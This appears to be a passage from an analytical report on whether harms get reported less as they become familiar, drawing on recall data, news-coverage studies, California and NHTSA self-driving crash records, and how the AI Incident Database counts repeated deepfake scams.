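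These low rates are not evidence of fatigue. A toaster's manufacturer usually doesn't know who bought it, so most owners never receive a notice. Others may have thrown the product away or decided that a cheap item isn't worth returning. To show fatigue, a researcher would have to find that similar people become less likely to respond as the number of notices grows.

Even a falling response rate to repeated notices would not be enough to show that people tire of them, because people who respond leave the group that gets the next notice. Suppose 60 of 100 car owners have a 50% chance of responding to any letter, and the other 40 never respond. The first letter brings in 30 owners, or 30%. The second goes to the remaining 70 and brings in 15, or 21%. The third goes to 55 and brings in seven or eight, about 14%. The response rate has fallen by more than half, although each willing owner still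 in the group is as likely to respond as before. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly varying how many earlier notices people receive and then sending everyone the same new one.

Ignoring a recall notice is different from failing to report a fault, because the notice tells owners about a problem that someone else has already found. An owner who ignores letters about an airbag recall may still report a brake failure. A low recall completion rate can even increase the number of reports, because unrepaired products keep failing.

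A recall could reduce complaints to a regulator, because an owner who knows that the manufacturer has admitted a fault can go straight to a dealer for a free repair and has little reason to tell the government as well. The manufacturer would still learn of the case. Recall completion rates cannot show how often owners skip the complaint, because they count only repairs.

### The surge in Toyota complaints

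Complaints about Toyota cars show that people can report a fault much more often once it is well known. In August 2009, a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus, a Toyota brand, near San Diego. The car sped out of control, killing an off-duty police officer and three members of his family. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats that autumn and millions more over sticking pedals in January 2010. News coverage was intense, and Congress held hearings.

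Drivers had been complaining to NHTSA about unintended acceleration in Toyotas for years. In mid-February 2010, the complaints it had received since 2000 included 34 alleged deaths. That number rose to 52 by early March and 89 by late May, when complaints totaled more than 6,200. People had reported more deaths in about three months than in the previous ten years. Unless Toyotas had suddenly become far more dangerous, most of the added deaths must have happened earlier and gone unreported at the time.

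This is a clear case of stimulated reporting. In 2011, NHTSA concluded that publicity was the main reason for the timing and volume of the complaints. At its request, NASA engineers had looked for an electronic fault that could cause the sudden acceleration and had not found one. NHTSA did confirm the two mechanical problems, with mats and pedals, but thought that in many other cases the driver had probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The surge therefore included both real events that people had not reported before and events unrelated to any defect. Anyone using the number of complaints to measure defects would have misjudged both how common they were and how that was changing over time.

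These drivers complained even though the problem was already familiar, perhaps because the alleged harm was deadly and its cause was disputed. A complaint could help prove their claim, support a lawsuit or bring about a recall. A surgeon whose stapler jams without hurting anyone has much less reason to report it to the government.

But a rule can keep a familiar harm out of public view even when people report every case. For staplers, such a rule limited the public record more than surgeons' willingness to report did. In 2016, the public file held about 0.8% of the reports filed under "staplers" (84 of roughly 10,000). Even if surgeons and manufacturers had reported every malfunction that year, more than 99% would have been missing from the public file under that name.

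## News and social media: how coverage changes as events repeat

Unlike device manufacturers, which must report failures under FDA rules, newspaper editors can choose which failures to cover. Their choices limit what the AIID and AIM can record.

The idea that novelty makes news owes much to *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), in which Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge examined how Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve factors that help an event become news. Unexpectedness favours rare or surprising events over routine ones. Continuity means that once a subject has made the headlines, editors tend to keep covering it for a while, even when later events would not have qualified on their own. Repeated events can therefore attract more coverage at first and less as they become routine.

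The economist Anthony Downs described a longer cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first a problem worries only experts, though it may already be severe. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and many people believe society can solve the problem quickly. As they realise what a solution would cost, some become discouraged or bored, and attention shifts to a newer problem. On this account, attention can fall even if the problem has not improved.

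### Unusual weather on Twitter

Thermometers measure the weather independently of what people post about it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, compared temperature records with 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016, tagged with locations in the continental United States. They counted a post as being about weather if it contained a word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 posts by hand.

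The researchers compared each county's temperature in a given week with its 1981–1990 average for that week of the year. They estimated how much the number of weather posts changed when a week was colder or warmer than this average, and whether the change was smaller in counties that had already had several such years. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, regional seasons, nationwide changes from year to year, and lasting differences between counties.

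People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold or a hot, humid week was unusually hot, but the effect faded as such weeks recurred. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the reference no longer brought extra posts once a county had seen such weeks for more than five years in a row. The effect of heat faded faster, although that estimate is less precise.

From this pattern, Moore and colleagues worked out which past years people use to judge what is normal:

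normal temperature = w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + … + w₈T₈

Here T₂ is the temperature in the same place and season two years ago, T₃ the temperature three years ago, and so on. The weights w add up to 1. The standard is based on weather from two to eight years ago, and years two to four matter most.

People who judge the weather against recent years can miss a steady trend. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with years that were, on average, four years earlier. Each year then seems 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 50 years, when the place has warmed by 2.5°C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 simulations of the US climate under high emissions and found that, on average, 26% of years in this century would seem cooler than normal.

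People might also stop mentioning unusual temperatures because they have adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of similar weather. By this rough measure, the temperatures still harmed people after they had become unremarkable.

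This is stronger evidence of a familiarity effect than the drug and crime studies, because the researchers compared responses to temperature anomalies of the same size and found that the bad effects persisted. But they had less than three years of posts, so they inferred the fading mainly by comparing places and seasons with different histories, rather than following the same people for a decade. News organisations wrote less than 5% of a sample of the posts, but their coverage may have influenced what other people posted about.

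Moore and colleagues also caution that storms, floods and wildfires may stay remarkable for longer than average temperatures do. The same may be true of extreme heat. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a study of 1,605 survey responses, found that people who had experienced more record-breaking days in 2022 were more likely to see that year's daytime heat as worse than in earlier years. The effect was small, at about 0.08 points on a five-point scale for every ten record days. People may keep noticing records after they stop noticing ordinary warm weeks. Similarly, the legal blogger who had tired of invented citations still wrote about the most extreme case.

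### Causes of death in the news

In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the causes of death reported in newspapers with those in official statistics. *Charting Death*, a later project on the same question, quotes their finding that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) shows that the imbalance persists. It compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people that year. The three outlets' coverage differed much less from one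 outlet to another than from the death statistics.

Our World in Data suggests that one reason heart disease gets little news coverage is its lack of novelty. It kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. But homicide also happens dozens of times a day in the United States, and it gets heavy coverage. Whether murders are rare or common, a murder has a culprit, a victim with a story and often a trial. Causes of death differ in much more than frequency, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing vehicle theft with minor theft.

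Following each cause over time avoids some of this problem. In *Death in the news*, Calvin Isch analysed 823,406 articles from major US outlets, covering 14 causes of death from 1999 to 2020, and found that changes in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, report one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, but 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

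That figure means that nearly all the variation in coverage had other causes, not that a doubling of deaths raises coverage by 2%. Deaths from a chronic disease change slowly, while one celebrity's diagnosis can multiply the number of articles for a month. Deaths would then explain little of the variation even if coverage grew exactly as fast as deaths over decades. Isch's result is a good reason not to use monthly article counts to track deaths, but it cannot show whether journalists lose interest as deaths become more common.

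The choice of news archive also affects the trends that researchers measure. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* found almost no correlation between how many people a cause kills and how much attention it gets. Attention to the leading causes rose steadily over the years in one archive, Media Cloud, but not in another, Nexis Uni.

### Coverage per COVID-19 death

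On 22 March 2020, more than half of the world's news coverage mentioned COVID-19, according to the GDELT Project's *Global News Coverage Of Covid-19 Continues To Decline*. By late May, the share had fallen to just over a quarter, even though more people were dying of the disease each day. The share of coverage per daily death therefore fell by more than half in about two months.

Some of that fall may have causes other than boredom with deaths. Many of the March stories were about closed schools, lost jobs and cancelled events. Also, an article on the day's death toll covers every death that day, so coverage per death drops as the toll rises, even if the newspaper runs one such article every day.

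Northeastern University's *Pandemic news coverage is falling, but cases keep rising* (2020) describes a similar decline in US coverage, based on 12.5 million articles. In late March, almost 75% of stories in leading online outlets mentioned the virus. That share then fell, while recorded cases rose to more than 33,000 a day by September.

Better testing exaggerates this contrast. At the US reporting rates given earlier, September's cases correspond to roughly 94,000 to 138,000 infections a day. In spring, the same number of infections would have produced 12,000 to 18,000 recorded cases a day, about the level of late March. Infections may therefore have been no more common in September than when coverage peaked, in which case the fall in coverage per infection came entirely from reduced coverage.

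Comparing individual states is more useful. Coverage in nearly every state followed the national curve, whatever was happening locally. When cases spiked sharply in Arizona in July, for example, coverage by the state's own news outlets did not rise to match. Northeastern University's Rahul Bhargava guesses that editors were reflecting a general "coronavirus fatigue", but the uniform pattern also suggests that local editors were following the national news.

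Joseph, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Local News Online and COVID in the U.S.*, examined 757,053 articles from 310 local outlets between April 2020 and February 2021. The share of articles about COVID-19 mainly followed the national death rate, but this link weakened as the election and other political events displaced the pandemic in the news. A given rise in deaths then brought less coverage than it would have in spring.

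During the COVID-19 pandemic, audiences seem to have lost interest before journalists did. *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in the four countries it covers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia page views about the disease fell sharply after an early peak, while news stories and cases remained numerous. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis that also attributed falling engagement with COVID-19 news to lower interest rather than less coverage. Editors who can see what people read have a reason to reduce coverage when interest falls.

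Even so, the disease held journalists' attention unusually long. *A topic among others*, which draws on interviews with 18 Finnish journalists, notes that coverage of other pandemics had dropped sharply soon after peaking.

### When other news crowds a story out

Coverage of an event also depends on what else happens that day. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters that occurred between 1968 and 2002. They measured how busy the news was by how much time US evening broadcasts gave their top three stories. Disasters were less likely to make the news, and less likely to receive US government relief, when they coincided with other big stories or the Olympic Games.

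The Olympics are useful for such a study because their dates are unrelated to how deadly an earthquake abroad is or how many earthquakes viewers have already heard about. If disasters get less coverage during the Games, competition for airtime is the likely reason.

Competition from other news probably also explains part of the decline in COVID-19 coverage. Bhargava found a large dip in every state in late May 2020, when George Floyd's murder by a police officer dominated the news, and coverage partly recovered in June. Familiarity would not explain this dip, because it would not rise and fall within weeks. The two explanations are harder to separate for the longer decline, since an election displaces a story more easily if readers are already tired of it. If coverage per event stays low even in weeks with little other news, competition cannot be the whole explanation. The same test would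 help explain a dip in news coverage of AI harms.

### Mass shootings

Commentators often say that Americans have grown numb to mass shootings. TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* argued in 2025 that coverage of a school shooting in Minneapolis had begun to dwindle by the same night. It did not measure the decline, but blamed both fading novelty and a crowded news cycle. It also cited a 2022 *Washington Post* headline saying that there were too many mass shootings for the US media to cover, which is a problem of capacity as much as of interest, and a report that many outlets had deliberately reduced coverage of the killers for fear of encouraging imitators.

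Changes in coverage are difficult to measure because a few shootings get most of the articles. Jason Silva, a researcher who studied five decades of *New York Times* reporting, told CAI (2019), a public radio station in Massachusetts, that the average shooting receives four or five articles. The paper had published around 500 about the 1999 Columbine school shooting. If 20 shootings in a period each get 4.5 articles, adding one with 500 articles raises the average to 28. If the next period has no such case, the average falls by 84%, even though the paper covers ordinary shootings just as it did before. The median would be a safer measure.

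The available figures don't show a steady decline in coverage of mass shootings. The Trace (2018) found that in the three months after the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, news articles mentioned gun-control terms 2.5 times as often as after earlier mass shootings. Parkland came almost two decades after Columbine, but its surviving students started a national protest movement, which gave journalists something new to report. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* found more online coverage at later dates, although the growth of online media may account for some of that.

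### Do people narrow a category as its examples become common?

A common harm could drop out of the record because people get bored of it, or because they stop seeing the milder cases as harm, as Moynihan suggested about crime. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested how the frequency of something affects what people count as an example of it.

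In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The effect persisted when the researchers warned students about the change, told them to be consistent, or offered them money to be consistent.

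The same thing happened with more complex judgements. Students saw more of the ambiguous faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. A similar widening of what people count as assault could help explain why Americans reported more assaults as crime fell in the 1990s.

A familiarity effect requires a category to narrow as examples of it become more common. Levari and colleagues tested this only once, in their fifth experiment, with 22 students. As the share of dots from the blue half of the color range rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call borderline dots blue. The estimated effect was about two-thirds as large as in the first experiment, though the margins of error overlap.

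The researchers never increased the number of threatening faces or unethical proposals, so it is only a reasonable guess from the other results that people would also narrow a moral category as wrongdoing spreads. In the dot experiment, students changed their minds about the ambiguous colours in the middle of the range but still called the bluest dots blue. By analogy, people would still see a death as a harm even if deaths became more common, but they might stop counting minor or doubtful cases as harms.

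Other experiments found the opposite effect. People searching images for a target tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which means that a more common harm would be easier to spot. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects and found that feedback matters. People widen the category when examples are rare and nobody tells them whether their answers were right. Someone deciding whether a chatbot's flattery counts as a harm seldom gets such feedback, so the blue-dot study may be the better guide. The blue-dot result also needs independent replication. In March 2026, a researcher who had reproduced the analysis of the first experiment nominated the study for replication on FORRT, a site that promotes reproducible research.

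### Fewer stories per event, more stories in total

Coverage per event can fall while total coverage grows. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) found that emotional responses to deaths weakened as the pandemic intensified, a pattern psychologists call psychophysical numbing. In one common model of numbing, the response grows with the logarithm of the number of deaths. If news coverage followed this model, a rise from 10 deaths a day to 100 would double the number of stories (the base-10 logarithm goes from 1 to 2) but cut the number of stories per death by 80%.

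One good article is usually enough for an incident database to record an event. If coverage of a crash falls from 40 articles to four, the crash still enters the database. The share of events recorded therefore depends on how many get no article at all. If stories are distributed among events at random, with an average of m stories per event, the share of events with at least one story is 1 − e^(−m).

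| Average stories per event | Events with at least one story |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 10% |

Halving coverage from 5 stories per event to 2.5 barely reduces the number of recorded events, but halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 removes almost half of them. Suppose events increase from 100 to 1,000 while average coverage falls from five stories to one. The number of stories doubles, from 500 to 1,000, and the number of recorded events rises from 99 to about 630. Recorded events would stay level only if average coverage fell about fiftyfold, to 0.1 stories per event. For a harm that starts with little coverage, such as an error that wastes someone's afternoon, the number of recorded events falls almost in proportion to coverage.

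Silva found that only about three-quarters of mass shootings receive coverage, because a few cases attract so many of the stories. If the average of 4.5 articles per shooting were spread at random, about 99% of shootings would get at least one. A database built from news reports can therefore miss a substantial share of events even when average coverage is high, and it can miss more of them over time if journalists concentrate on the most dramatic cases.

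## Self-driving cars: news-based counts compared with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer the best available check on news-based counts of an AI harm, because some companies must report crashes whether or not journalists cover them. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report their collisions and the miles they drive. Researchers can therefore compare AIID entries with the number of reported collisions and the miles driven.

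*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares news-based counts of self-driving car incidents with mandatory crash reports. The news-based data consist of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AIID, with 565 reports in total, covering July 2014 to February 2025. More than half of those 128 months had no incidents.

### How closely the AIID follows the state's records

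In the months both records cover, the AIID has 0 to 4 incidents a month and the state has 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures is 0.123, which means that a linear relationship accounts for about 1.5% of the variation. Because news reports can lag behind crashes, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The strongest correlation, with the AIID two months behind, was 0.199 and not statistically significant.

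They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", using the level and recent trend of each series. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

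(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The two records could not have agreed in 46 of the months. The AIID had no incidents in those months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", and the state's record was never in that phase. The two records agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

The researchers also used an algorithm that detects lasting shifts in the level of a series. It found five in the state's collision data, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the AIID, it found only the February 2021 and November 2024 shifts, plus one in October 2022 that does not appear in the state's data. Abraham and colleagues think the missed shifts probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the withdrawal of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

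Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its collisions in the state's record then fell to almost zero. In the AIID, the average monthly level was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attributed this to a surge in media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reader of the AIID would have had no sign that a major source of crashes had stopped operating.

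Reading the AIID's entries worked better than counting them. The researchers could identify Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023, from the descriptions. But they already knew the industry's history, so this doesn't show that a panel could do the same for an unfamiliar harm.

### Which crashes each record covers

The paper gives the overlap as January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months, but that period has only 74. A series of 85 months ending in February 2025 would begin in February 2018. The paper also gives 0 as the lowest number of collisions the state recorded in a month, yet says the state recorded at least one in every month from January 2019. An earlier start could explain the zero, but then a month with no collisions should have counted as "no evidenced occurrence", and no month did. The relationship between the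 two counts is probably weak whichever dates are right, but the exact figures need checking.

A larger problem is that the two records cover different events. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, applies to vehicles operating under a testing permit. A company must report within ten days if its vehicle is "in any manner involved" in a collision that damages property or injures or kills someone. The rule does not cover vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which companies need to offer a fully commercial service. A bill in the California Legislature would have required reports in both phases from July 2025. Without such a requirement, recorded collisions can fall when a company moves from testing to deployment, even if its cars crash just as often.

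California's file also includes crashes in which a human was driving the test vehicle. There is no reason for an incident database to include such a crash if the human driver caused it in an ordinary way. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) began with 615 California reports from April 2018 to January 2024 and kept only the 322 crashes that occurred in autonomous mode and involved exactly two vehicles.

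Some of the AIID incidents could never appear in the state's file. One is about the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards wildfires, and another is about allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Tesla's cars in these incidents had a human supervising them, so they don't count as autonomous under the state's rules. A few other incidents happened outside California.

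### How much agreement to expect

Even if journalists and editors treated every crash the same way every year, the correlation would be well below 1, because the AIID has so few incidents. The 615 California reports average about nine a month. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID recorded 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents, or 0.8 a month. If all 39 were California collisions, the reporting rate would be about 9%.

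Suppose that each collision has a fixed chance p of entering the AIID, and that monthly collisions have mean m and variance V. The expected correlation between the two series is then

r = √( pV ÷ ((1 − p)m + pV) ).

With p = 0.09, m = 9 and a standard deviation of 5 collisions (V = 25), r is about 0.46. If half of the AIID's incidents are unrelated to California's collisions, r drops to about 0.25. The standard deviation is a guess based on the range of 0 to 22, but the result shows that a constant reporting rate could produce a low correlation. With 74 months of data, a measured correlation of 0.123 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.34.

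Abraham and colleagues' result shows that monthly AIID counts are a poor guide to monthly crashes. It doesn't establish the cause, because a falling reporting rate, a constant but very low one, or a mismatch in coverage could each produce the same result.

### A smaller share of AI incidents, but a larger number

The OECD's monitor, AIM, is a second news-based source. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it, and some come and go. According to a news summary of that paper, autonomous vehicles fell from nearly 18% of media-reported AI incidents in 2022 to under 8% in 2025, while the total rose from 92 to 324 incidents a month.

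This could look like fading interest in self-driving crashes, but the number of incidents rose:

- 2022: 18% of 92 ≈ 17 a month
- 2025: 8% of 324 ≈ 26 a month

The share fell because other kinds of incident grew faster. The same seems to have happened in the AIID. TIME reports that autonomous vehicles were among the most frequently cited systems there before 2023, but deepfake videos have since overtaken them. The overall rise in AIM also partly reflects the growing volume of AI news. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that the number of incidents increased while their share of all AI-related news events remained stable.

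Self-driving cars also drove many more miles in 2025 than in 2022. Mengesha and colleagues cite industry figures showing that autonomous vehicles had driven a total of 44 million miles in the United States by about June 2023, so the distance in 2022 alone must have been less. For 2025 they estimate 187 million miles, at least four times the 2022 distance. Media-reported incidents rose by a factor of only about 1.6, so incidents per mile fell by more than 60%. The comparison is rough because AIM covers the whole world and the mileage covers only the United States.

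Either a familiarity effect or safer cars could produce such a fall. Federal crash reports somewhat support the second explanation. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 reports of automated-driving crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million. Reports per million miles therefore fell 42%, from 9.4 to 5.4.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain, however. It is the average of two estimates, which scale up a running total for Waymo, the largest operator, by assuming its share of the industry was 49% or 68%. The lower share alone would give about 4.4 reports per million miles in 2025, and the higher one about 7.5. The rate falls by more than half in the first case and by a fifth in the second. The rules for reporting crashes also changed halfway through the year.

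### The federal order and its 2025 amendment

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Companies have to report only the more serious Level 2 crashes. For both technologies, the order applies only if the system was in use at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

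Companies have strong reasons to comply, since penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies must also report crashes they learn about from outside sources, including news stories and lawsuits, even before verifying the facts. NHTSA checks police reports, media reports and consumer complaints for crashes companies have missed.

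NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, raised the threshold for reporting automated-driving crashes. Under the earlier version, any injury or property damage made such a crash reportable, according to a law firm's summary, Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023).

| Crash of a vehicle with an automated driving system | Before the amendment | Since 16 June 2025 |
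|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag, tow-away, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report | Report within five days |
| Other crash with damage over $1,000 | Report | Report the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved | Report | Report the following month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit it | Report | No report, unless the first row applies |

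The crashes that disappear from the record are mainly minor bumps in which someone else drove into the automated car. An injury that doesn't send anyone to hospital also no longer triggers a report by itself. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, only one now has to report the crash unless another has different information, so the number of reports can fall even if the number of crashes stays the same.

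NHTSA explains why it raised the reporting threshold in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). After reviewing thousands of reports, the agency concluded that minor "fender bender" incidents were less likely to give it useful information, and it wanted to concentrate on more severe events. The change resembles WHO's decision to stop counting H1N1 cases and the FDA's use of summaries for known device faults. It is also a rare example of a regulator doing this for an everyday AI harm after gaining experience with it. However, the agency based its decision on which reports help it find defects, and it did not say that the crashes had become too common to matter.

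Reports from before and after the amendment are not directly comparable, and Mengesha and colleagues did not adjust for the change. At the 2024 rate of reports per mile, the 187 million miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reports, roughly 740 more than they counted. If 60% of those miles came after the amendment, about 1,060 of the expected reports would have fallen under the new rules, and the amendment would have had to remove seven in ten of them to explain the whole decline. That seems like a lot, but NHTSA designed the amendment to filter out a type of crash it says was frequent, so the new rules could account for a substantial part of the decline.

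The order doesn't collect mileage either. Some commenters asked NHTSA to add it, but the agency refused, saying the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a means of making "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between monitoring incidents and comparing risks. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year under the current rules, more than five times the 2025 figure. Even if the count grew that much, the risk per mile could be rising or falling.

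Better data may come from California. The state DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* page now lists 2026 reporting requirements, with separate templates for collisions, miles travelled, braking events and vehicles that become stuck.

### Has reporting per crash fallen?

Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by the miles that companies reported to California. Over the four years to November 2024, there were 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents was flat and the rate per million miles trended downward, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). They interpret this as a sign that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, kept the number of incidents up.

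A rate per mile can't reveal a familiarity effect, because it combines two quantities:

incidents per mile = crashes per mile × share of crashes that enter the database.

A news-based count can fall because cars become safer or because editors and contributors lose interest. The researchers adjusted their deepfake series for media attention but not the self-driving car series, reasoning that spikes in coverage after a fatal crash are short-lived. That may be true, but a gradual loss of interest would go unnoticed.

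To settle the matter, a researcher would have to calculate the second term, the reporting rate, directly. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports every month, so the researcher could collect every automated-driving crash that met a standard that stayed the same before and after June 2025, such as air bag deployment. After removing duplicate reports, they would search the AIID for each crash by date, place and company. The share found each year is that year's reporting rate. If the rate fell among crashes of similar severity as crashes became more common, that would be evidence of a familiarity effect.

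Severity should come from the crash reports. The AIID field that Abraham and colleagues used measures an incident's wider impact, and neither the 2016 death of a Tesla driver nor the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car was in its most severe category.

Searching a news archive for the same crashes would also help, because the AIID can miss a crash that newspapers covered. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, note that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of limits in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. If the share of crashes in the news stayed level while the share in the AIID fell, the database would be the cause, not journalists. Comparing Waymo with a company new to the roads would help show whether journalists had lost interest in self-driving crashes in general or only in one operator.

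Such a study would need a fair number of crashes. With 100 comparable crashes in each of two years, a fall in the reporting rate from 20% to 10% would mean 20 recorded incidents in the first year and 10 in the second. The margin of error on that ten-point difference is also about ten points, so a study of this size could barely detect even a halving of the reporting rate.

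## Deepfake scams and invented court citations in AI incident databases

Self-driving car companies must report crashes, but nobody has to report a deepfake scam or an invented court citation. Both harms produce many nearly identical cases, so their trend in a news-based database depends heavily on how its editors handle repeated cases.

### How the AIID counts repeated events

In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, the AIID held just over 400 incidents, more than twice as many as a year earlier. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, expected the growth curve to "soon become vertical" as companies released generative AI. They proposed a new category, the "variant", for an incident that has the same causes as one already in the database, does similar harm and involves the same AI systems.

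If editors applied the "variant" category strictly, the number of incidents would measure how many kinds of failure exist rather than how often each one happens. Editors could record a thousand court filings with citations that ChatGPT invented as one incident and 999 variants.

Editors can merge a coordinated campaign into one incident, but they give many repeated events their own numbers. Atherton's quarterly roundups of new entries, for example, list many similar scams separately. Variants are difficult to identify partly because editors need to know which AI system was involved. Someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone rarely learns which program cloned it, and Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

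The entries therefore differ enormously in size:

| AIID entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1477 | A Florida couple asked to pay a fake vet bill for their missing puppy |
| 1478 | A Florida family targeted with the same trick over a different dog |
| 1300 | Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses at least 19 times |
| 1266 | Sexual images of at least 400 minors at a Mexican school |
| 1256 | Investment adverts that defrauded 5,000 Swedes of 500 million kronor |

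Some scams have both a central entry and separate entries for individual cases. "Quantum AI", a fake investment scheme, has operated in many countries since about 2020. Atherton describes work to make Incident 1236 its central entry, but individual Quantum AI adverts still have their own incident numbers, including ones that impersonated an Irish politician and an Australian mining magnate. By contrast, the AIID has one main entry for the sexualized images that the chatbot Grok produced for users of X from late December 2025. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour, about five times the number of incidents in the whole database at the time.

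Some of these choices have no correct answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud, and some lost their children to foster care. Editors could count one incident or one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended.

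Paeth and colleagues also say that journalists may merge many events into a larger story and leave out the details that editors need for separate entries. This could produce a familiarity effect even if the number of articles stays the same. For example, ten articles about a new type of scam may describe ten victims, but once the scam is common, ten articles may describe "a wave of scams", and the AIID may get one entry or none.

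### Deepfake scams are familiar but still recorded

In the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". The previous roundup had already noted how ordinary it had become. These scams were still one of the AIID's largest categories in 2026, which suggests that the database does not drop harms as soon as they become routine.

| Period | New AIID entries | Entries on AI-enabled scams | Share |
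|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 – January 2026 | 108 | 27 | 25% |
| February – April 2026 | 109 | 22 | 20% |
| May – July 2026 | 148 | 27 | 18% |

The first scam figure is the number of titles that describe a scam using AI-generated or AI-altered material. The other two figures are Atherton's own, so the categories may not match exactly.

The number of scam entries stayed roughly level while the total number of entries grew. Without a survey of AI-enabled scams, we cannot tell whether the number of scams also stayed level or whether it grew and a smaller share reached the database.

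The editors' searches also affect these numbers. From February to April 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans for incidents the database had missed. At least nine of the 22 scam entries in that period came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of the scams dated from 2023 or 2024. Without those nine, scam entries would have fallen from 27 in the previous quarter to 13.

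In the next quarter, reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search back through the country's local news. The search produced 15 entries, including 14 of the quarter's 25 entries on political influence. Kosovo has fewer than two million people, yet a reader who took the entries as a measure of prevalence would have thought it had more political deepfakes than any other country.

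Trends over several years are harder to attribute to a single search. According to Booth, reported incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October the 2025 total had passed 2024's. Reports of malicious uses of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, grew the most, to about eight times their 2022 level. Reports of incidents involving people's interactions with AI, such as delusions linked to chatbots, also rose. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

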